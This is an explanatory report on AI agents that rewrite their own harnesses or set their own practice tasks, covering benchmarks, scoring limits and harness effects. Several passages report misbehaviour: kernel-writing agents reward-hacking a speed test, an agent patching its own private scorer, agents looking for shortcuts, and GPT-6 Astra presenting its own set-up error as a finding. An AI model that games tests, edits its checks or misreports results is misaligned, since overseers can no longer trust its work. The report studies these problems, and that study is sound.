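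| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | Research code (FML-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
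| Weco's human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent's gains over the starting agent clearly carried over to new tasks, but its results against Weco's human-built agent are more mixed. The two are level on research code, and the final agent's lead in machine-learning competitions is only about as large as the statistical uncertainty. Its lead in programming contests is large, but Weco's agent was easy to beat there because, even after two years of engineering, it was no better than the stripped-down starting agent.

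The weather forecasting result is the most surprising, because the loop included no similar tasks. Both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement to the forecasting program in all three attempts, while the other two agents found a comparable one in at most one attempt. However, this benchmark contains only one task.

It is also uncertain whether Weco's agent is the best that people have built. It scored higher than six other research agents on FML-Bench, but the margins were small and the comparison left out the agent designed by the benchmark's creators. AIDE² has therefore surpassed one strong human-designed agent on some kinds of work, but this doesn't show that it surpasses the best of them.

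A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In programming contests with a larger budget, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the original one. But in machine-learning competitions, Claude Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the new harness. Harness improvements may matter less for a model that already works well without them.

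### What the final agent does differently

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent develops solutions in five styles, including a cautious one, a radical rewrite and a simple, robust one. At most steps, it chooses a style that has scored well or that it has rarely tried. Every fifth step, it develops its best solution in a different style. When one line of work stops improving, the agent can change approach without discarding its existing work.

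The final agent also replaces the full history in each prompt with a short summary. The starting agent included every earlier solution and its output, and some runs ended early because the prompt became too long for the model to read. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts. If at least 15% of recent solutions have crashed, the agent also includes as many as three of the most common error messages in the prompt.

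Some of the evolved code has no effect. For example, one rule penalises solutions whose high scores look like luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. They can't say which parts of the agent produce the gains.

The agent also patched the private scoring script for a practice task, which had failed on every test case if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the broken scorer instead of exploiting it. Still, some of the rise in the grade may have come from this repair and not from better research. An agent that can patch its own scorer could also do so dishonestly.

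Reward hacking fell in a separate test, in which the agents wrote kernels (small programs for graphics chips) and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel that had looked faster by itself crashed in the training program or lost more than half of its speed-up.

The rate was 55% (about 21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent, 32% (about 12) for the final agent and 39% (about 15) for Weco's agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance. The loop added an instruction to the agent's prompts reminding the model that a hidden test would score its work, which may have caused the fall.

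### The ignition test

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\, \Phi_k)$$

where the improver $I_k$ uses feedback $\Phi_k$ to turn version $X_k$ into the next version. In recursive self-improvement, $I$ has to get better as well as $X$. In the main AIDE² run it could not, because Weco's human-built agent did the rewriting from beginning to end. The research agents improved, but none of them ever rewrote its successor.

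Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. They put version 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in that role. Both started with version 47 as the agent to improve, and each completed three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47 got close to its final level in about 20 steps and the human-built agent in about 40, but three runs each are too few to show that version 47 was really faster. The researchers say a conclusive test would cost too much. Still, these runs show that an agent from the loop could take over the human-built agent's job without an obvious loss.

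Better agents may not always be better at self-improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that an agent's score on coding problems is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Its system chooses parents by the combined success rate of each agent and all its descendants, so a mediocre agent can be chosen if its descendants perform well.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wu, Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that in limited settings systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has shown that this improvement reliably accelerates.

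### Why the loops stall

The average grades in the ignition test ended very close to the main run's 0.778, which suggests that further rewriting brought little improvement. One general cause of such plateaus is a fixed scorer. Alex Iacob, a researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, says that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it".

Suppose an agent passes 48 of 50 tests. A rewrite that makes it better at a hundred other things can add at most two passes, and if it doesn't help with those two tests, the loop will see no difference and discard it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states the limit formally. If the score starts at $V_0$ and cannot exceed 1, the gains $\eta_t$ from all rounds together satisfy

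$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0$$

so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

Noise is the other common cause. Most loops keep any change that raises the score, which exposes them to the winner's curse that misled AutoTavern's agents. An agent with a lucky score can replace a better one, and later agents may then be rejected even if they are better, because they have to beat that inflated score.

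*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) measured how often this happens. Small language models solved school mathematics problems while another language model proposed changes to their prompts, and a set of 40 questions was used to decide which changes to keep. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule still accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help on a separate check. The weakest model ended 4.9 percentage points worse than it began.

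Shawn's remedy is to demand stronger evidence, in the form of a bet. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and only questions that exactly one of them gets right count. The new version starts with a stake of $E = 1$. After each of these questions, the stake changes to

$$E \leftarrow E\,(1 + \lambda(2w - 1))$$

where $w$ is 1 if the new version was right and 0 if the old one was. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the change only if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed run. A version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there.

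In a test with one real improvement hidden among useless changes, this rule accepted only the real one. The usual rule also accepted useless changes, which made up 30% to 42% of everything it kept. But when the real improvement was smaller, the stricter rule gained 14 points, compared with 18 for the usual rule. The 5% limit also applies to each change separately, so the rule could still accept about five out of a hundred useless changes. Shawn tested only small models and prompt edits, but AIDE² has the same problem, and each of its tests costs much more.

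Reusing the same test questions makes the problem worse, because the search gradually fits its changes to those questions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes giving the search only a pass-or-fail result for each change, not the scores.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a run with both a weak scorer and a lenient acceptance rule, in which an agent wrote skills for a robot arm over 123 rounds. For much of the run, the scorer used a crude sphere around the arm's base to judge what the arm could reach, so the agent learned from wrong information. Once the existing skills passed every test, the acceptance rule did not require any improvement. It let through about two dozen changes that had been tested only on situations the agent had already seen.

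### The Red Queen method

If a fixed scorer limits the agent, one option is to improve the scorer too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) does this. The method is named after the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Its search runs in stages called epochs.

1. During an epoch, one AI scorer stays frozen and judges all the agents, so that their scores are comparable.
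2. Meanwhile, the search also evolves rival scorers and tests them against human judgements or other known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current scorer only if it does better on those known answers.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old scorer, and the next epoch begins.

Checking the scorers against a set of known answers keeps them from drifting into agreement with the agents they judge. If measurement error is at most $\eta$, a replacement scorer can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate on that set than its predecessor.

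The method also allows for luck when it ranks agents. An agent with $S$ successes and $F$ failures gets the score

$$\text{BB}_\epsilon = \text{Quantile}_\epsilon\left[\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)\right]$$

which is a cautious estimate of its true success rate. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, an agent that passed 9 of 10 tasks scores about 0.64, while one that passed 80 of 100 scores about 0.73. The second agent ranks higher because there is much more evidence for its success rate.

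On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the Red Queen search used an evolving code reviewer alongside the ordinary tests. Its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with a fixed scorer. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind both agents, passed 68.8% with a simple harness at the same level of reasoning effort. The two searches were level at first, but the fixed-scorer search then stopped finding better agents while the Red Queen search kept improving, as expected from the argument about ceilings. The lead may be small, though. The agents' pass rates all fit a test of 28 tasks, in which case the difference is two tasks.

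The method matters more where no automatic test exists, as in writing research papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best Red Queen writer, compared with 21.8% from the fixed-scorer search. But one of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, and no human reviewed the papers. The strictest reviewer, built by other researchers, accepted only 5% of the Red Queen papers, up from 1%.

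In Olympiad proofs, the Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had designed for this task. Without the Red Queen's own grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The agent also earned full marks less often, so it has at best matched the human-designed system.

Evolving the scorer can correct a known bias toward AI-written papers. AI reviewers from the fixed-scorer search accepted these papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of real conference decisions.

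The method raises the limit on improvement but does not remove it, because human judgements still decide which scorer is better. Once a scorer is more reliable than those judgements, the system has no direct way to detect further improvement.

### RSI Bench

All these systems left their language models unchanged. A loop that produced better models would have to do the research that goes into training them. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) measures how well current agents do that research. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, published the benchmark on 2 December 2026. Its 45 tasks, from about 60 researchers, cover ten areas such as choosing training data, designing models and making them run faster.

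Each task gives the agent a working solution, called the baseline, and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100 chip to improve on it. A hidden test then scores the result. If the baseline scores $b$, the agent's submission scores $s$ and the best conceivable score is $s^*$, the agent receives

$$100 \times \frac{s-b}{s^*-b}$$

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of problems. An agent that solves 74% has closed $(74-11)/(100-11)$, or 71%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A submission worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

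Each of 13 models made three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. On pre-training, when a model first learns from a huge body of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Models were also far behind people in Epoch AI's test of whether they can invent a training method. Yi and Gosai report that agents stop too early, test the wrong ideas and look for shortcuts. They conclude that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived.

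The scores do not show how far the agents are from human researchers, because the announcement gives no human results. A perfect score is impossible on some tasks, so a leading expert might also score well below 100. Twelve hours on one chip is also very little for pre-training experiments. Each attempt covers a single piece of research, so the benchmark tests the skills a self-improving system would need, but not repeated self-improvement.

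The scores are rising from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra closed 24.9% of the gap, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7%. That 4.8-point increase is larger than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and its closest rival.

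## Tool use and computer work, and agents that set their own practice tasks

AIDE² and the other agents that rewrote their own code kept the same language model and practised on tasks that people supplied. A language model can also train its own weights on tasks it invents. This works when a program can check the answers, but becomes unreliable when the model has to judge them itself. On computer work, one self-editing agent scored well above a group of students, but the best models remain far behind professionals on most paid projects.

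*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to have models produce their own practice material: expert-written examples are scarce and expensive, and a model that already matches its human supervisors may have little left to learn from them.

### A model that writes its own exercises

In board games, the rules determine the winner, and a copy of the player provides an opponent of the right strength. A language model practising reasoning needs a supply of suitably hard problems and a way to check its answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes short programming exercises as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver.

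Each exercise is built around a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** write a program that fits the given inputs and outputs.

If the program doubles a number and adds one, a deduction exercise might be to find the output when the input is 5, and the matching abduction exercise would be to find the input that gives 11.

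One round of training has four steps.

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier exercises and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program. If it works, Python records the true output, and if it crashes, the system discards the exercise.
3. The solver attempts the exercise several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights that both roles share. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for exercises of useful difficulty.

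The proposer's reward depends on $\bar{r}$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, then $\bar{r} = 0.25$ and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If all eight succeed, the exercise is too easy and the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if none succeed, because the solver can't learn from an exercise it never gets right. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for old kinds of exercise, which pushes it towards harder ones.

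The formula gives the highest reward for exercises that the solver almost never solves, since one success in eight attempts scores 0.875. Zhao and colleagues, however, describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models practised only on code, but their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Other models trained on expert-chosen coding problems gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models benefited more. Versions of Qwen's coding model with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall.

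Across coding and mathematics, the best model beat earlier small models by 1.8 points on average, even though those had trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples. This result does not show that it outperforms people. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to this stage of training, because Qwen had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code.

Practice on games can help with reasoning too. In 2025, SPIRAL trained language models through self-play on simple text games, including tic-tac-toe and a version of poker with three cards. The models then did better on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although they had not practiced such problems. As in Absolute Zero, the scoring was reliable because the rules of each game determined the winner.

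Later work applied the same idea to tools. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions that take several web searches to answer, and a solver learns to find the answers. Both start from the same language model and train without human-written questions, but they still depend on a search engine for outside facts. AREX-2 also reports transfer from coding tasks to web research.

### Agreement instead of a checker

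Python can check a program's output, but it can't check most answers written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (2025) gets around this by treating agreement among a model's answers as a sign of correctness. It makes two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct.

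The two copies take turns to train. While the Solver stays frozen, the Challenger learns to write questions on which the Solver's answers disagree. The Challenger then stays frozen while the Solver trains on a selection of those questions. Paper Notes' *R-Zero*, an online summary of the research, gives the Challenger's reward as

$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

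where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward peaks when half of them match. The table compares it with the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero, assuming eight attempts at each question.

| Attempts that are correct (Absolute Zero) or match the most common answer (R-Zero) | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
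| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

It makes sense for R-Zero to avoid the hardest questions, because if eight attempts produce eight different answers, the "most common" answer is little more than a guess. Absolute Zero can reward very hard exercises because running the code in Python gives the right answer even when the solver rarely finds it.

After three rounds, R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of one small Qwen model by 6.49 points, but the training labels became less accurate. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that, judged against a stronger language model's answers, 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. Huang, one of R-Zero's researchers, acknowledged to VentureBeat that this decline is a fundamental problem for such systems.

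### The gap between generating and verifying

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying the factors to confirm the answer is easy. A model can learn from such problems by producing many answers and training on the ones that pass the check. If the model does the checking itself and is no better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, its judgments add no new information, and training on them reinforces its existing mistakes.

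A majority vote can create a gap of this kind, but only on questions that the model usually gets right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability $q$ on each attempt, and its mistakes are independent. A vote among three attempts is then right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

This comes to 0.648 for $q = 0.6$ and 0.352 for $q = 0.4$, so the vote is more reliable than a single attempt in the first case and less reliable in the second. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.

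The assumption that mistakes are independent is also optimistic, because all the votes come from the same model, which may repeat the same mistake every time. KataGo had a similar problem when it practised against copies of itself that misjudged rings of stones in the same way.

These problems get worse as the questions get harder. *AERO* (2026) measured the accuracy of majority-vote labels over five rounds with another small Qwen model. By the last round, only 35.06% were correct. AERO's own method of correcting labels did substantially better, but its accuracy also fell.

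The true decline may be somewhat smaller than measured. AERO's questions had no answer key, so the researchers used answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 as a reference. DeepSeek-R1 also makes mistakes, probably more on harder questions, and each one could make a correct label look wrong.

A model can improve even as its labels get worse. In *VisPlay* (2025), which applied the method to questions about images, label accuracy fell from about 72% to 61% as the questions got harder. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%. At the start, the labels were right much more often than the model, which explains how it could learn from them. If the labels continue to worsen while the model improves, that advantage will disappear.

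Having some known answers seems to help. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) started with some human-labelled problems and then had the model label others over three rounds. Label accuracy rose each round, even though the selected problems became harder. This was an easier setting than R-Zero's, however, because the model labelled problems from an existing collection instead of inventing new ones to challenge itself.

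*J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge that learns alongside the proposer and the solver. The judge's verdicts are useful only if it recognises right answers more reliably than the solver produces them.

None of these experiments produced results close to the best human performance. They show that small models can improve by practising on tasks they set themselves, and that the improvement depends on how their answers are checked. A model's own vote on the right answer becomes less accurate as tasks get harder, while checks that use Python or the rules of a game stay accurate.

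### Using a computer

Computer work can often be scored reliably too, because a script can check whether the agent saved the right file or changed the right setting. OSWorld-Verified tests agents this way on ordinary desktop programs. Its human baseline of about 72% comes from computer science students who tried the tasks for the original OSWorld. They had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before, so people who use them every day would probably have scored higher.

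Ouroboros, an agent that edits its own code, reportedly scored 90.69% on OSWorld-Verified. That is far above the students' score, but it doesn't show that the agent surpasses expert users. Measuring how much the self-editing helped would require running the same language model in the original harness. The model can account for most of such a score, as GPT-6 Astra did in the Red Queen experiment on software engineering.

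New models have also brought rapid progress on computer use without any self-editing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports a score of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. OSWorld 2.0 is a different test from OSWorld-Verified, so the 72.6% does not show that GPT-6 Astra matched the students.

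Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete long tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* reports version 4.0 scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures compare models only with one another, so they measure progress but not how the models compare with an expert programmer.

The card game Slay the Spire is more useful for comparing models with the best human players. Epoch AI had models play it by looking at the screen and clicking, as a person would. The best models now win most runs at the easiest setting but few at the hardest. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

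Knowledge of the game from training data explains only part of this performance. Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so the researchers also tested the models on its 2026 sequel, which appears less in their training data. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top players. That setting is easier than the hardest one in the original game, where Astra won 17%, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra played better.

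### Work that people are paid to do

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including architecture, video editing, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare each AI submission with the work of a paid professional. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer tests also used stronger harnesses, so better models account for only part of the rise. Professionals still did better work than Claude Fable 5 on about five out of six projects.

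Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks can make AI look more useful than it is, because benchmarks tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade and companies sometimes train their models to do well on them.

In October, six models each attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

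Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is two thirds of the way to that point, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. They also say that human work of the same quality would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

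A small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models shows why such work needs checking. Astra gave the models too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities, and an employer who trusted the report would have mistaken a set-up error for a real result.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

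Newer models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a further November test of those two models and four others. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

This is strong evidence that current models can't do such jobs unaided, since the standard was competent work, not the best anyone has done. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the models had a single attempt, whereas an employee whose first draft fell short could use the comments to improve it.

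### A tax system that learns from corrections

OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built Tax AI, a system that does receive such comments. It prepared about 7,000 US tax returns for a network of accounting firms during one tax season (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026, *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex*). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped improve Tax AI between versions.

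1. Tax AI reads a client's documents and fills in the return, keeping a record of where each value came from.
2. An accountant corrects the draft and files it.
3. The system compares the draft with the filed return, field by field, and groups similar differences together.
4. People help to separate real errors from other differences, such as an accountant's personal preference. A repeated error then becomes a test with known answers.
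5. Codex looks for the cause, changes the code and runs the new test along with older ones.
6. Engineers review the change and decide whether to release it.

Suppose Tax AI keeps leaving blank the number of days a client rented out a property, and accountants keep filling it in. Codex can check whether Tax AI failed to find the number in the documents or found it but put it in the wrong place. Each fix changes the harness, and the next batch of returns shows whether the fix worked.

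When Tax AI launched, about 25% of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct. Six weeks later, 86% did. These percentages count the returns that pass a threshold, so they can rise much more than the system's accuracy does. For example, if every return improved from 74% to 76% correct, the measure would jump from 0% to 100%. But the shares of returns with at least 90% of fields correct, and with every field correct, grew even faster, so the gains went beyond small improvements around the 75% threshold. Tax AI also took on more complicated returns as the season went on, so the figures may understate its improvement.

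OpenAI says the system saves accountants about a third of their preparation time and lets them handle 50% more returns. The two figures are consistent, because accountants who need two thirds as long for each return can prepare one and a half times as many. OpenAI also mentions an accountant whose preparation time fell by 92%, from 180 hours in one year to 15 in the next, which is far from typical.

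People did much of the work behind this improvement. Tax AI needed about six weeks and "substantial engineering oversight" to reach 90% on rental properties, both in the share of its entries that were correct and in the share of required entries that it found. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the overall gain came from Codex's changes and how much from the engineers. Tax AI would not count as self-improving under Yang and colleagues' definition, which requires a loop that runs without continuing human corrections.

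The accountants' corrections solve the problem R-Zero ran into, since the labels come from people who know the work and have to file the result. But the filed return is also the answer key, so Tax AI can match the accountants on this measure but can never beat them. If it found a deduction they had missed and they still left it out of the return, its answer would count as an error.

Tax work that depends on judgement remains much harder for AI than filling in forms. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests general models on 50 professional assignments that require investigating a client's records and noticing things the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model, passed 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

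## Learning an unfamiliar environment from scratch

Accountants corrected Tax AI's mistakes, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to work out the rules, and sometimes the goal, for itself. In short puzzle games that come without instructions, the best models now need fewer moves than a typical person who solves them. But models released earlier in 2026 played a long board game up to 30 times without improving.

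### Why skill in one game may be useless in another

A trained game-playing agent's skill fits one set of rules. If Generals.io changed what each command did, for example, the self-play agent that topped its rankings would keep making moves suited to the old rules.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a set of games built to test whether an agent can learn new rules as it plays. It divides the task into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. In one game, cd82, the player sees coloured shapes and a few unlabelled controls. Pressing the controls reveals that one turns a container and another dips it in paint (exploration). The player must then work out that the container's position determines where the paint goes (modelling), that a picture in the top-left corner is the pattern to reproduce (goal-setting), and which sequence of turns and dips will produce it (planning).

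In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of 160 recorded attempts from spring 2026, the most common failure was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the effects of both controls by its sixth move, but it never combined them into a plan and scored zero.

Knowledge of other games often hurt the models' performance. They mistook the new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others, then wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Completing a level could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model never recovered from that error.

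Human advice about one game may not help with the next either. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three of the games and tried them on others. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't explain how.

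The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a check, they asked whether one short program could solve two of the games. They also tested random play to make sure it would rarely solve any level beyond the easy opening ones.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its annual competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, which makes them a better test. Scores on the public games mean little by themselves, because the foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

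To measure human performance, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Participants saw each game only once and received no instructions. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

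The foundation describes the result as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

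### How the score works

The score measures how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out the rules. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, its score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. One that takes 20 scores 25%. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive. In official tests, the agent in the first example would actually score zero, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions.

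Later levels count for more because they combine everything the player has learned. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that completes only the first two levels can score at most 3/15, or 20%.

The foundation revised the scoring in April 2026. The baseline for each level had come from the second-best human player, and no level could score above 100%. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, so such a strict baseline partly measured luck. The foundation switched the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level. It also raised the cap to 115%, so a strong player could make up for one weak level.

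At the time, the revision raised scores by only about half a percentage point. It matters more now because it lowered the standard for a perfect score. An agent at 100% has now matched a typical person among those who finished, whereas the old rule would have required it to do nearly as well as the best of about ten people on every level.

That is still well above the average participant, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

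### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores came from two harnesses. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. It keeps a model's written replies from one move to the next but discards the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this held back GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had to work out the game again after every move, without its earlier plans and insights. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. That is room for about 40 full grids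 at most, at 4,096 cells each, and a single late level can take 50 moves.

The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning between moves and replaces a long history with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning. In OpenAI's July experiment, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text.

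The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before the March launch | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

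The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness, but its scores for the other models match their adapter scores. Which company leads depends on the harness, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead under the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra ahead under the adapter.

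### Was it the harness or the model?

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

The harness clearly matters a great deal, but that headline is overstated. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got nearly everything right on the harder ones. In the standard harness, scores also rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra in under two months.

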